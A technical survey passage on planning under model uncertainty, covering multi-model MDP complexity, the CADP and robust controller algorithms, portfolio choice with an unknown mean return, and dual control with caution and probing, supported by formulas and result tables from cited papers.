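Steimle and colleagues show that the resulting search problem, finding the best policy for several models, is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) credits Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch with the corresponding result for infinite horizons.

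Finding one rule that works under every model can be hard even when each model is trivial to solve alone, as a logic puzzle shows. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a model and each variable becomes a state. The agent visits the variables in order and chooses true or false at each one. Under a given model, a choice that satisfies that model's clause ends the run with a reward of 1. Any other choice moves the run to the next variable, or ends it with no reward if there are no variables left. The agent earns 1 under every model exactly when its choices satisfy every clause, so finding choices that work for all the models means solving the puzzle.

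The class of permitted policies also affects how hard the problem is. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) compares these classes in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where the agent sees only limited evidence about the state. A multi-model problem with a prior is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is θ. For finite horizons, finding the best rule that uses only the time and the latest observation is NP-complete, and such a rule never needs to randomise. Allowing the rule to use the full history makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe to be harder. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that, for POMDPs as a class, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the best time-dependent policy unless P = NP.

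### Adjusting the weights by coordinate ascent

Su and Petrik's algorithm, Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP), deals with the circularity by starting from a complete policy and improving it repeatedly:

1. Work forward in time, computing how likely the current policy is to reach each state under each model, and multiply by the prior weights.
2. Work backward from the last step, choosing at each state the action with the highest weighted value.
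3. Recompute the weights for the new policy and repeat until its value stops rising.

The forward pass takes little computation because θ never changes, so the algorithm can follow each model separately, carrying its weight from state to state according to that model's transition probabilities. The weights remain correct throughout the backward pass because, when the algorithm reaches step t, it has changed the policy only at later steps, which don't affect how the agent arrives at step t. Each update therefore leaves the policy's value the same or raises it. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the process must end, though in the worst case it could take exponentially many rounds.

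Su and Petrik point out that CADP may miss the best policy because it improves one state at a time, and reaching the best policy may require changing two or more states together. In the problem where a win and a safe payout look alike, CADP stays at "safe, safe" if it starts there, but it finds the policy worth 1.115 in a single backward pass if it starts by playing the machine in round one.

To test CADP, Su and Petrik sampled one set of models to compute policies and another to evaluate them. They used five test problems:

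- Riverswim, a standard exploration problem with 20 states
- a pest-control problem with 51 states and 1,000 training models
- a version of the pest-control problem with only 100 training models
- an inventory problem with 20 states
- an HIV treatment problem with 4 states

The comparison included WSU and MixTS. WSU solves a single model with averaged transition probabilities and rewards. MixTS is a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from the posterior and acts as if that model were true, so its policy depends on history. The table gives mean returns over 15 steps for HIV treatment and 50 steps for the rest.

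| Problem | CADP | WSU | Averaged model | MixTS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverswim | 204 | 203 | 201 | 167 | 210 |
| Pest control | −361 | −542 | −704 | −1,761 | −168 |
| Pest control, fewer models | −1,067 | −1,915 | −2,147 | −2,857 | −882 |
| Inventory | 323 | 323 | 323 | 327 | 332 |
| HIV treatment (thousands) | 42 | 42 | 42 | −1 | 53 |

Adjusting the weights made a large difference in pest control and almost none elsewhere. On three of the problems, even solving the averaged model scored within 3 points of CADP. CADP also took longer than WSU, running for 5.4 minutes on the smaller pest-control problem compared with just under one minute for WSU.

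CADP also beat the history-dependent algorithms in nearly every comparison. Two general POMDP solvers, QMDP and POMCP, failed to finish within 900 minutes on three of the five problems and returned worse policies than CADP on the other two. MixTS beat CADP only on the inventory problem, by 4 points. The returns of the two methods had standard deviations of 47 and 58 points, so this lead is weak evidence that MixTS is better there.

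The best history-dependent policy is always at least as good as the best state-feedback policy, but these algorithms didn't find it. MixTS has performance guarantees only over long horizons, which may explain its poor results over 50 steps. The oracle column gives an upper bound on how much memory could have added. On these test models, no policy could have beaten CADP by more than 6 points in Riverswim, or by more than 185 in the smaller pest-control problem.

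The loss from lacking memory can grow over longer horizons. Suppose the machine problem continues for many rounds and the agent sees only the round number. Its best plan is to take the safe option every time, which earns 0.55 per round. An agent with memory can learn which machine it has and will eventually average (0.80 + 0.55)/2 = 0.675 per round. The memoryless agent therefore falls about 0.125 further behind each round. Su and Petrik prove that in some problems no state-feedback policy avoids this kind of steadily growing loss.

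### Adding a little memory

A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states, which places it between a state-feedback policy and one with full memory. After each observation, it chooses an action based on that observation and its current memory state, then updates its memory. With one memory state, it has no memory of the past, and each additional state lets it distinguish more histories.

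Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, optimise such controllers for problems where the true model is one of a known set. They assume no prior and judge a controller by its performance under the worst model in the set. In their introductory example, an agent has to get past an obstacle that may be in any of three places. The agent can't see its position, only whether its current row contains an obstacle, and a wind sometimes blows it south. A controller with two memory states determines where the obstacle is and moves up at least twice to allow for the wind. Controllers designed for one obstacle position hit the obstacle at least once on average in at least one other position.

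One algorithm alternates between finding the model on which the current controller does worst and adjusting the controller to do better on that model. Checking every model would be too slow for large sets, so a verification tool uses the parts that the models share to find the worst one. Improving the controller on one model can make it worse on another, so the algorithm keeps the best controller it has found.

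Galesloot and colleagues tested the new algorithm on six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 models, allowing an hour for each run. The competing methods could handle only ten models at a time. Some solved each model separately and kept the most robust policy, while others maximised average performance over the ten. On the largest problem, the best competitor achieved 64% of the new algorithm's worst-case value. Part of that gap came from the new algorithm's use of all the models, but when limited to ten, it still achieved 91% of the value it reached with all of them. With this restriction, it beat the best competitor on five of the six problems. Engineers often train neural policies across simulators by picking a model at random in each round. This approach was competitive on a problem with 140 models but much worse on the largest one.

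### Planning for the worst model

Optimising for the worst model can lead to quite different behaviour from optimising for the average. In the machine problem, a policy optimised for the worst model never tries the machine. Taking the safe option twice guarantees 1.10, while the fully adaptive policy earns only 0.68 if the machine is bad.

The two criteria are nevertheless closely related. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, show that choosing the worst model is equivalent to choosing the worst prior. For a finite set of models and a finite horizon,

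$$\max_\pi\,\min_\theta\,J(\pi,\theta)\;=\;\min_p\,\max_\pi\,\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,J(\pi,\theta)$$

where J(π, θ) is the policy's value when θ is true, and the agent may choose at random among complete history-dependent plans. The best worst-case value therefore equals the highest ex-ante value under the least favourable prior. For the machine, that prior is certain that the machine is bad.

Their algorithm uses this relationship by finding the worst prior under its current value estimates, improving the estimates from that prior, and repeating until its upper and lower bounds nearly meet. In tests with a robot that has to collect good rocks from a small grid, the resulting policies collected almost as much reward as policies designed for each model separately, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong model. But computing time rose quickly with the number of models. On a three-by-three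 grid, the algorithm took about twice as long as solving the models separately when there were two models, 18 times as long when there were three, and 65 times as long when there were four. In a second set of problems, about experts who disagree on how to protect an endangered bird, it finished only one of seven cases within an hour when the experts could disagree about every part of the model.

Worst-case planning also gives the agent a reason to act randomly and to remember its random choices. Suppose there are two models, A and B. The agent observes nothing and acts twice, earning 1 only if it names the correct model both times. If the models are equally likely, always naming A is optimal and earns 0.5 on average. In the worst case, that plan earns nothing, and so does every other deterministic plan. If the agent instead picks a model by flipping a coin and names it both times, it earns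 an expected 0.5 under either model. Two memory states are enough to store the result of the flip. Without them, the agent has to flip again, and its chance of naming the correct model twice falls to 0.25.

The complexity paper by Bovy and colleagues shows that forgetting its own coin flips also makes planning harder for an agent. Finding the best worst-case rule based on the time and the latest observation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is at least as hard as any problem in NP, whereas the same task with a prior is NP-complete. When the agent observes nothing, as in the naming problem, the worst-case problem is also NP-complete if the agent has at least as many memory states as models, because it can randomly pick a complete plan at the start and remember which one. With any fixed ratio of memory states to models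 below one, the problem remains as hard as the polynomial one. When the agent does receive observations, having as many memory states as models isn't enough in general, because the agent may need all of its memory to store what it has seen.

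## Investing when the average return is unknown

An investor deciding how much stock to hold needs to know its volatility and average return. They can estimate volatility fairly accurately from frequent price data, but even decades of data leave the average return uncertain. In a standard model of this problem, we can calculate exactly what the oracle, the committed investor and the fully adaptive investor would do, and what each policy is worth. The investor sees the stock's price whether or not they own any, so their trades don't affect what they learn.

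### Three investors and their shares

The stock's price S follows

$$\frac{dS}{S}=(r+\sigma\theta)\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

where r is the riskless interest rate, σ is the stock's volatility and dW is random noise. The hidden parameter θ is the stock's average return above r per unit of volatility. The investor knows r and σ and has a Normal prior for θ with mean m and variance v. They keep a fraction π of their wealth in the stock, can change it at any time without cost, and care only about their wealth X at a final date T.

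The investor's utility from wealth X is X^{1−γ}/(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion. Relative risk aversion is constant, so an investor who knows θ holds the same fraction of wealth in stock whether rich or poor. When γ = 1, the utility is the logarithm of wealth. *Welfare effects of information and rationality in portfolio decisions under parameter uncertainty* (Longo and Mainini, 2017) cites evidence that γ usually lies between 1 and 10.

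It is convenient to work with the investor's exposure, a = σπ. A risky strategy's certainty-equivalent return is the riskless return that would give the same expected utility. If θ is the true parameter and the investor keeps a constant exposure a, this return exceeds r by

$$a\theta-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma a^2$$

per year. The oracle knows θ and maximises this expression by choosing a = θ/γ, so its share in stock is θ/(σγ).

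The committed investor has to choose without knowing θ and can't revise the choice. Over T years, θ contributes aθT to the logarithm of final wealth, and the prior variance of this contribution is a²vT². Averaging expected utility over the prior gives a certainty-equivalent return above r of

$$am-\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\big(\gamma+(\gamma-1)vT\big)$$

The best share is therefore m/(σ(γ + (γ−1)vT)). The term (γ−1)vT grows with T because an error in the guess about θ affects returns every year, whereas price noise partly cancels over time. Averaging the oracle's shares over the prior would give m/(σγ), which omits this term. The committed investor can't gain by scheduling a different exposure for each year, because an uneven schedule with the same total exposure has the same expected gain and the same risk from θ, but more risk from price noise.

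The learner is the fully adaptive investor. After t years of watching the price, their posterior for θ is Normal with mean m_t and variance v_t = v/(1 + vt). The variance falls on a fixed schedule, so the belief state consists of time, wealth and m_t. The learner's maximum expected utility has the form

$$\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\exp\Big\{(1-\gamma)\big(r(T-t)+C_t m_t^2+K_t\big)\Big\}$$

where x is current wealth and C_t and K_t depend only on time. Substituting this form into the continuous-time version of the belief-state Bellman equation shows that the learner should choose a to maximise

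$$a m_t-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma a^2-2(\gamma-1)v_tC_tm_t\,a$$

The last term is there because a rising price makes a stockholder richer and also raises their estimate of θ. Stock therefore pays off most when the future already looks good, which makes it less attractive to an investor with γ above 1. Solving for C_t, which is zero at T, gives C_t = (T−t)/(2(γ + (γ−1)v_t(T−t))), and the learner's share is

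$$\pi_t=\frac{m_t}{\sigma\big(\gamma+(\gamma-1)v_t(T-t)\big)}$$

At t = 0, this is the committed investor's share, so the two investors start with the same portfolio. Their portfolios differ as soon as the price moves.

### What the rules earn

Suppose m = 0.4, v = 0.04, γ = 5, T = 10 and σ = 0.2. The stock is then expected to return 8 percentage points a year more than the riskless asset, and the standard deviation of that estimate is 4 points. Let D = γ + (γ−1)vT, which is 6.6 here. The committed investor's certainty-equivalent return above r is m²/(2D). Longo and Mainini's closed-form solutions imply that the learner and the oracle earn this amount plus, respectively,

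$$\frac{\gamma\ln(D/\gamma)-(\gamma-1)\ln(1+vT)}{2(\gamma-1)T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\ln(D/\gamma)}{2(\gamma-1)T}$$

The table also includes an investor who re-plans continuously but never updates the prior. At time t, this investor uses the committed investor's formula with the remaining time T − t in place of T.

| Investor | Opening share | Closing share | Certainty-equivalent return above r, per year |
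|---|---|---|---|
| Re-plans, never updates | 30% | 40% | 1.18% |
| Committed | 30% | 30% | 1.21% |
| Learner | 30% | depends on prices | 1.26% |
| Oracle | depends on θ | same as opening | 1.56% |

The oracle's figure is its value before it learns θ. Its certainty-equivalent return, calculated at each θ and then averaged over the prior, is 2.0%. The oracle's figure is lower than this average because a risk-averse investor discounts for the uncertainty about which θ it will be told.

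Re-planning without updating does worst because it counts only part of the risk from θ. If θ is low, the investor has already lost money by year five and will keep earning poor returns afterwards. The committed investor allows for this risk over all ten years. At year five, the investor who re-plans ignores the first five years and applies the prior to the remaining five as if θ had just been drawn. The risk from θ looks smaller over the shorter horizon, so they buy more stock. Ignoring the past is justified only if the investor's beliefs already account for it. Re-planning without updating considers only the future, as the conditional standard does, but weights θ by the prior, as the ex-ante standard does, and it is optimal under neither.

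A re-planner that does update earns the full 1.26%. At time t, it puts m_t, v_t and T − t into the committed investor's formula and gets exactly the learner's share. It loses nothing by ignoring future learning. The learner's certainty-equivalent return exceeds that of the best fixed plan by an amount that depends on v_t and the remaining time, but not on m_t or wealth. The investor's choices can't change this amount, so leaving it out doesn't affect which share looks best.

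In the earlier problem of locking in 0.56 per round, holding the posterior fixed led to a mistake that the agent couldn't undo, but here the investor can reverse any trade. The exact agreement also depends on the Normal prior. With other priors, the benefit of learning generally depends on what the investor has seen, and the learner and the committed investor generally open with different shares.

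### What learning is worth

In this example, learning adds about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about half a percent of initial wealth over the ten years. That is 15% of the gap between the committed investor and the oracle. The gain is small because the investor learns about θ slowly from prices. After ten years, the standard deviation of the learner's beliefs has fallen only from 0.20 to 0.17. The learner's share can still change substantially. After five years, the posterior mean could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.5, giving a share of 26% or 44%. Learning adds more for investors who take larger positions, and with γ = 1 it would add 0.32 points a year.

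Longo and Mainini separated the value of updating beliefs from the value of the extra term in the learner's denominator, which allows for later changes in beliefs. They found that most of the benefit came from updating or from knowing θ outright, and very little from the extra term. The same is true here. An investor who holds the plug-in share m/(σγ), which is 40%, for all ten years earns 1.09%. Updating the mean but still treating it as exact raises this to 1.24%, and including the extra term raises it to 1.26%. But the committed investor, who never updates, earns 1.21% by holding less stock to allow for their own uncertainty, which is most of the gain from updating.

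*The Role of Learning in Dynamic Portfolio Decisions* (Brennan, 1998) showed that the prospect of learning makes investors hold more stock if they are more risk tolerant than an investor with logarithmic utility, and less if they are less tolerant. Similarly, the extra term in the learner's formula reduces the share relative to the plug-in share if γ is above 1 and increases it if γ is below 1. Relative to the committed share, however, the prospect of learning has no effect at the start. Whether there is an effect, and how large it is, therefore depends on what one assumes a non-learning investor would do.

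The reduction for uncertainty also grows with the horizon T, and the opening share falls to zero as T increases without limit. In *Optimal investment in ambiguous financial markets with learning*, Bäuerle and Mahayni (2023) found that with an infinite horizon, investors who dislike both risk and uncertainty about the return distribution follow a maximin rule, choosing the investment that does best in the worst case. If investors can also bet against the stock, the worst θ is zero, because at that value neither holding the stock nor betting against it offers a reward for the risk.

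Barberis (2000), in *Investing for the Long Run When Returns Are Predictable*, found that when investors can partly forecast returns, ignoring uncertainty about the parameters can lead a long-horizon investor to hold far too much stock. Xia (2001), in *Learning about Predictability*, found that ignoring learning can be costly when the investor doesn't know how well a variable forecasts returns. *Bayesian learning for the Markowitz portfolio selection problem* (2018) also found a benefit from learning for investors who trade off the mean and variance of their final wealth. Rogers, whose work Longo and Mainini review, found that adjusting the portfolio only at fixed dates, as his "relaxed" investor does, costs little compared with not knowing the parameters.

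All these values are averages over the prior, and learning can hurt at a particular θ. *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (Pohlschmidt and Zhu, 2026) compares a committed investor with one who learns from prices, using a utility function under which the amount invested, rather than the fraction, is independent of wealth. Learning always had a positive ex-ante value. But for some true average returns, the learner did worse when results were averaged only over price noise. In the baseline case, these returns had a total prior probability of 0.247.

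They trace the result to two opposing effects. Learning corrects a position that is too large or too small for the true θ, and this benefit grows with the square of the initial error. Learning also makes the investor trade on noise, and the resulting loss is the same at every θ. If the committed position is already right, learning only adds noise. Over sufficiently short horizons, learning does worse than committing whenever the squared error in the initial estimate is less than half the prior variance. Under a Normal prior, the probability of this is about 52%.

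By the same calculation, the learner in the ten-year example does worse than the committed investor when θ is between 0.18 and 0.43, which has a prior probability of about 42%. The loss is never more than 0.04 percentage points a year. It is largest when θ is 0.30, because the oracle would then hold exactly 30%. Outside this range, the learner can gain much more, for example 0.18 points if θ is 0 and 0.54 points if θ is 0.8. Pohlschmidt and Zhu probably found a lower chance of doing worse because their investor starts out far less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for the average return instead of 4.

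### A method for many assets

Learning is harder to implement with many assets, because an investor may have to track a high-dimensional posterior. *Breaking the Dimensional Barrier* (Huh and Koo, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving out learning. The investor's prior for the unknown parameters θ is a fixed distribution q, which may come from any statistical procedure and is never updated. The investor commits to a policy that maximises ex-ante expected utility under q. This policy is "θ-blind", meaning that it may depend on time, wealth and observable market factors, but not on θ.

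The algorithm has two stages. In the first, a neural network takes the observable state and outputs a portfolio. The algorithm repeatedly draws a θ, holds it fixed while simulating a path of wealth, and calculates how a small change in each network weight would have changed the final utility. It then adjusts the weights to raise average utility. Because the network never receives θ as an input, training produces a compromise that works well across all the draws.

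The second stage corrects the network's output using the fact that a small change to an optimal portfolio can't improve the objective. At a given state, the algorithm simulates many paths under the trained policy for different values of θ. It estimates how much an extra unit of wealth would be worth under each θ, and how quickly that value falls as wealth rises. It then averages these quantities over q and solves a system of linear equations for the corrected portfolio. The correction requires many simulations at every state, so Huh and Koo can also train the network to imitate the corrected portfolios.

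Huh and Koo tested the method on simulated markets with 5 to 100 stocks, using γ = 2 and a horizon of 1.5 years. The target was the many-asset version of the committed investor's constant share, and the error was the typical distance between the opening portfolio and this target. They compared both stages with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns from the rewards of its own trial actions and doesn't use the simulator's equations. In the "aligned" markets, the investor is most uncertain about the average returns of the portfolios that are also most volatile. In the "misaligned" markets, the two patterns differ. For aligned markets, the uncertainty level in the table corresponds to v in the one-stock model. These are the errors with 100 stocks:

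| Market | Uncertainty | First stage | Second stage | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.000005 | 0.17 |
| Aligned | 0.01 | 0.0026 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Aligned | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.18 |
| Misaligned | 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.0009 | 0.17 |
| Misaligned | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.0093 | 0.18 |

The second stage was far more accurate than PPO throughout. The first stage was usually more accurate than PPO too, but it was less accurate in the misaligned markets with the most uncertainty, except when there were only five stocks. In a second set of tests, the average return varied over time and its changes were correlated with price movements. The second stage's errors stayed below 0.0004, while PPO's ranged from 0.06 to more than 9. Huh and Koo attribute PPO's largest errors to training that diverged. They suggest that PPO struggles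 because it receives a reward only at the end and has to explore in many dimensions.

The small errors in these tests are weaker evidence about parameter uncertainty than they seem. To reduce noise in the second stage, Huh and Koo replace the average of θ times the value of extra wealth with the product of the two averages. This drops the covariance between them, which alone accounts for the difference between the committed share and the plug-in share in the one-stock model. In the aligned markets, dropping it would leave an error that grows almost tenfold with each tenfold increase in uncertainty, as the reported errors do. With ten stocks, they are 0.000011, 0.00011 and 0.0010.

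The second stage therefore seems to find the plug-in portfolio, which is close to the target only because the horizon is short and the uncertainty small. Even at the highest uncertainty level, the aligned plug-in portfolio is only 7.5% larger than the target. In the ten-year example, it would be 32% larger. Huh and Koo warn that the shortcut can fail when uncertainty is extreme, and recommend estimating the full average then.

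If the second stage does find the plug-in portfolio, the target portfolios must also be very small. With ten stocks, the target's distance from holding no stock would be about 0.014, while PPO's error was about 0.1. Buying nothing would have come closer to the target than PPO did, so beating PPO by a wide margin is weak evidence that a method is good.

### Which weights the optimum needs

The second stage rests on a first-order condition that Huh and Koo derive for the best θ-blind policy. Let p^θ(t, x) be the value of an extra unit of wealth at time t and wealth x when θ is true, and let p_x^θ be its rate of change with wealth. For one stock, the condition is

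$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\,\sigma\theta\,p^\theta(t,x)+\sigma^2\pi(t,x)\,x\,p^\theta_x(t,x)\,\big]=0$$

at every time and wealth level. The average weights each θ by its prior probability, whatever state the investor is in. But an investor who has held stock for years and is now rich has evidence that θ is high, so the weights should depend on the state, as in the multi-model problem.

Huh and Koo don't make this argument, although they note that a policy with memory would need posterior weights and that time and wealth alone don't summarise what the investor has observed. Their derivation correctly starts from a joint expectation over θ and the path of wealth, but then averages over θ separately at each wealth level, as if wealth and θ were independent.

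The ten-year example shows what this changes. For an exposure a_t that depends only on time, the prior-weighted condition becomes

$$\gamma a_t=m-(\gamma-1)v\int_t^T a_s\,ds$$

Differentiating the ex-ante value directly gives nearly the same equation for the best fixed schedule, but with an integral that runs from 0 to T. The prior-weighted condition omits the exposure the investor has already had, which is the same mistake as re-planning without updating. Its solution is

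$$a_t=\frac{m}{\gamma}\,e^{-(\gamma-1)v(T-t)/\gamma}$$

The share invested in stock rises from 29% to 40%, and the certainty-equivalent return is 1.18%, compared with 1.21% for the constant share. The constant share satisfies the prior-weighted condition only at time zero.

Prior weights and state-conditional weights are equal if the state has the same probability distribution under every θ. This holds at the start, when wealth is given, and for as long as the investor holds no stock. It also holds in any problem where θ affects rewards but not which states the agent reaches. Huh and Koo measure errors only at time zero, when wealth carries no information about θ. They also plot one simulated path against a benchmark that keeps q fixed and recomputes the share for the remaining horizon. That benchmark is the investor who re-plans without updating, so matching it closely after the start does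 not indicate optimality.

Wealth can in fact reveal almost everything the learner knows. Let D_t = γ + (γ−1)v_t(T−t), so that D_0 is the D used above. If the investor follows the learner's policy, their wealth at time t satisfies

$$\ln\frac{X_t}{X_0e^{rt}}=\frac{m_t^2}{2v_tD_t}-\frac{m^2}{2vD_0}-\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{D_0+vt}{D_0}$$

Time and wealth therefore determine m_t except for its sign. In the example, the chance that m_t falls to zero within the ten years is about 0.02%. A state-feedback policy can calculate m_t from current wealth by assuming it is positive, then hold the learner's share. If m_t does reach zero, the policy can sell all the stock and stop trading. This policy earns almost exactly the learner's 1.26%, so wealth is nearly enough information here, just as a record of past winnings was enough in the machine problem. With many stocks, wealth is still one number and can't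 determine each stock's posterior mean, so such a policy would fall further behind the learner.

The best θ-blind policy thus depends on what Huh and Koo's restriction is meant to rule out. If the investor may respond to wealth in any way, the best policy uses wealth to learn about θ and comes close to the learner. If even indirect learning is ruled out, the best policy is the constant share. The prior-weighted condition leads to neither policy.

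## Actions that also produce information

The investor in the stock market saw every price, whatever they owned, so re-planning with an updated posterior was as good as planning for future learning. An agent that learns about a system by acting on it also has to consider what it will learn from each action. If it doesn't, it can update its beliefs correctly at every step and still earn less than the fully adaptive policy.

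Ex-ante and conditional optimality still agree when actions also produce information, because an action's conditional value includes the later rewards gained from that information. An agent that ignores those rewards can choose suboptimally by both standards.

According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), the control theorist Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the process towards the objective and probe it, disturbing it to learn how it responds. Feldbaum called this *dual control*.

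### Four controllers

Suppose the state x of a system follows

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+c+\varepsilon_t$$

where u is the controller's action and ε is random noise. The controller knows a and c but not b, the effect of its action. It updates its beliefs about b after every step, and it can use them in at least four ways:

- A certainty-equivalent controller plugs in its best estimate of b and acts as if the estimate were exact.
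- A cautious controller allows for its present uncertainty about b, but plans as if b were drawn afresh at each step, so that there would be nothing to learn.
- A re-planner knows that b is constant but, as before, plans as if it would never learn more about it.
- A fully adaptive controller plans for what it will observe and learn.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated several controllers in two-step problems. Two of these problems differ only in the prior mean of b. In both, a is 0.7, c is 3.5, the noise variance is 0.2 and the prior variance of b is 0.5. The state starts at zero, and the cost, ½[x₁² + x₂² + 0.2(u₀² + u₁²)], penalizes deviations from zero and large control inputs.

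| Controller | First action, prior mean −0.5 | Expected cost | First action, prior mean 0 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Re-planner | 2.13 | about 12.6 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Fully adaptive | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

Bar-Shalom and Tse gave every controller the best second action for its posterior, so the costs differ only because of the first action. Their "open-loop optimal feedback" controller takes the same first actions as the cautious controller described here. The re-planner's first actions follow from the same parameters, and its cost of about 12.6 is interpolated from the costs of nearby actions.

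When the prior mean is −0.5, the certainty-equivalent controller acts far too strongly, and the other three do about equally well. The re-planner is the most conservative because its calculation assumes that any error about b will recur at the second step and can't be corrected. The fully adaptive controller's calculation includes the information gained by then. Its first action is slightly smaller than that of the cautious controller, whose calculation assumes no learning and so gives less reason to wait.

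When the prior mean of b is zero, the first three controllers apply no force. On average, a push in either direction would have no effect on the state, but it would use force and add variance. Applying no force gives them no information about b, so they apply none at the second step either. The fully adaptive controller pushes with a force of 1.67, which reduces the variance of its belief about b from 0.50 to about 0.06. The push adds about 1.0 to the cost at the first step and reduces the cost at the second by about 7.5. An equally hard push in the other direction would work just as well, because the push serves only to provide information about b.

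Bar-Shalom and Tse tested seven sets of parameters. In the six with a nonzero prior mean, the cautious controller's cost was within 5% of the optimum, while the certainty-equivalent controller's cost was 5% to 37% above it. Probing therefore mattered greatly when the prior mean was zero but hardly at all in the other six cases, partly because a controller with only two steps has little time to use what it learns. In those six cases, the controllers also learned about b by accident, since even a controller that ignored learning would apply a nonzero input.

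### Caution and probing as parts of the cost

To see where caution and probing come from, take a single step with a = 1 and c = 0. Let b have mean m and variance v, and let the noise have variance q. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=(x_0+mu)^2+vu^2+q,\qquad v_1=\frac{vq}{q+vu^2}$$

where v₁ is the variance of b after the controller has seen x₁. The term (x₀ + mu)² is what a certainty-equivalent controller minimises. The term vu² is a reason for caution, as in Brainard's problem. The formula for v₁ gives a reason to probe, because a stronger action leaves less uncertainty about b.

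Over longer horizons, Bar-Shalom and Tse approximate the expected cost by a sum of three parts. The deterministic part is the cost along a planned path with no randomness. The cautionary part comes from uncertainty that the current action can't reduce, although the action affects how much that uncertainty adds to the expected cost. The probing part comes from uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and the current action can reduce that uncertainty.

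Amman and Tucci (2017), in *The DUAL Approach in an Infinite Horizon Model*, build on work by Tse, Bar-Shalom and Kendrick to derive formulas for the three parts when the horizon is infinite. In their numerical example, b has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the noise has a variance of 1, force carries no penalty, and the controller discounts each later period by 5%. If the state starts at 1, the best first action is 2.0 when only the deterministic part counts, 1.0 when the cautionary part is added, and about 1.28 when all three parts count. Excluding a fixed 9.5 due to noise, the total expected costs of these actions are 0.475, 0.328 and 0.298. Most of the improvement over the certainty-equivalent action therefore comes from caution, and the rest comes from probing.

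These formulas probably understate the value of probing. They calculate the probing part along a path without noise, so it disappears if the first action is expected to bring the state to zero. But noise will keep moving the state away from zero, and the controller will need a good estimate of b to bring it back.

Probing is also most useful when ordinary control yields the least information. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a problem that the economist Edward Prescott analysed in 1972. The controller chooses an input u and observes uθ plus noise. In their example, the immediate cost is lowest when u equals the posterior mean of θ, so a controller that minimises only this cost chooses a small input when the mean is near zero, and learns little. The optimal policy they compute uses a larger input when the mean is near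 zero and the variance is large, and otherwise stays close to the posterior mean.

It can also be optimal not to probe at all. Suppose that in this example the posterior mean is exactly zero, the posterior variance is P, the noise has a variance of 1, and only one later period counts, with a weight of 0.5. An input of u then adds u² to the current cost and lowers the later cost by reducing the posterior variance from P to P/(1 + u²P). Probing is worthwhile only if P is above about 1.41. With P = 3, the best input is about 0.61 or −0.61.

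A controller that plans to learn sometimes acts less strongly than a cautious one. MacRae (1972), in *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, calculated first actions for a four-step version of the system in the table, using an approximation for future learning. With a prior mean of −0.5 and a prior variance of 0.5, the cautious controller's first action was 3.58, while the controller that planned to learn chose 3.06. With a prior variance of 2, the cautious controller chose 1.53 and the other chose 1.76. MacRae's explanation is that the controller will know more later even without experimenting, so it can sometimes do better by waiting, but if it is very uncertain at the start, it has to begin learning at once.

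### When certainty equivalence is optimal

The theorem of Simon (1956) and Theil (1957) lets a controller with a linear system and a quadratic cost replace additive unknowns with their means. The controller must know the effects of its actions, and those actions must not change the distribution of the unknowns.

A single step shows why this works. Suppose the unknown θ is added to the state, so that x₁ = x₀ + u + θ + ε, and θ has mean m and variance v. Then

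$$\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=(x_0+u+m)^2+v+q,\qquad v_1=\frac{vq}{q+v}$$

The variance terms v and q in the cost don't depend on u, so there is no reason for caution. The controller can subtract the effect of its action from what it observes, so the remaining uncertainty v₁ doesn't depend on u either, and there is nothing to gain from probing. Both conclusions fail when the effect of the action is unknown, because the unknown b multiplies u.

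In control theory, an action has no *dual effect* if it can't change the variance or higher moments of later beliefs. Certainty equivalence and the absence of a dual effect usually occur together, but not always. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* reports a counterexample by Derpich and Yüksel, in which the action changes the accuracy of later estimates, yet the certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal.

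*On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows that a seller who knows how strongly demand responds to price can learn the rest of the demand function without experimenting with prices. If the seller doesn't know this response, the prices it sets affect how quickly it learns.

Fefferman, Guillén Pegueroles and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly*, solve a problem of the Simon–Theil type completely. A particle starts at zero and moves according to

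$$dq=(a+u)\,dt+dW$$

where a is an unknown constant drift. The cost per unit of time is q² + u². If the controller knew a, the best push would be

$$u=-\tanh(T-t)\,q-\big[1-\operatorname{sech}(T-t)\big]\,a$$

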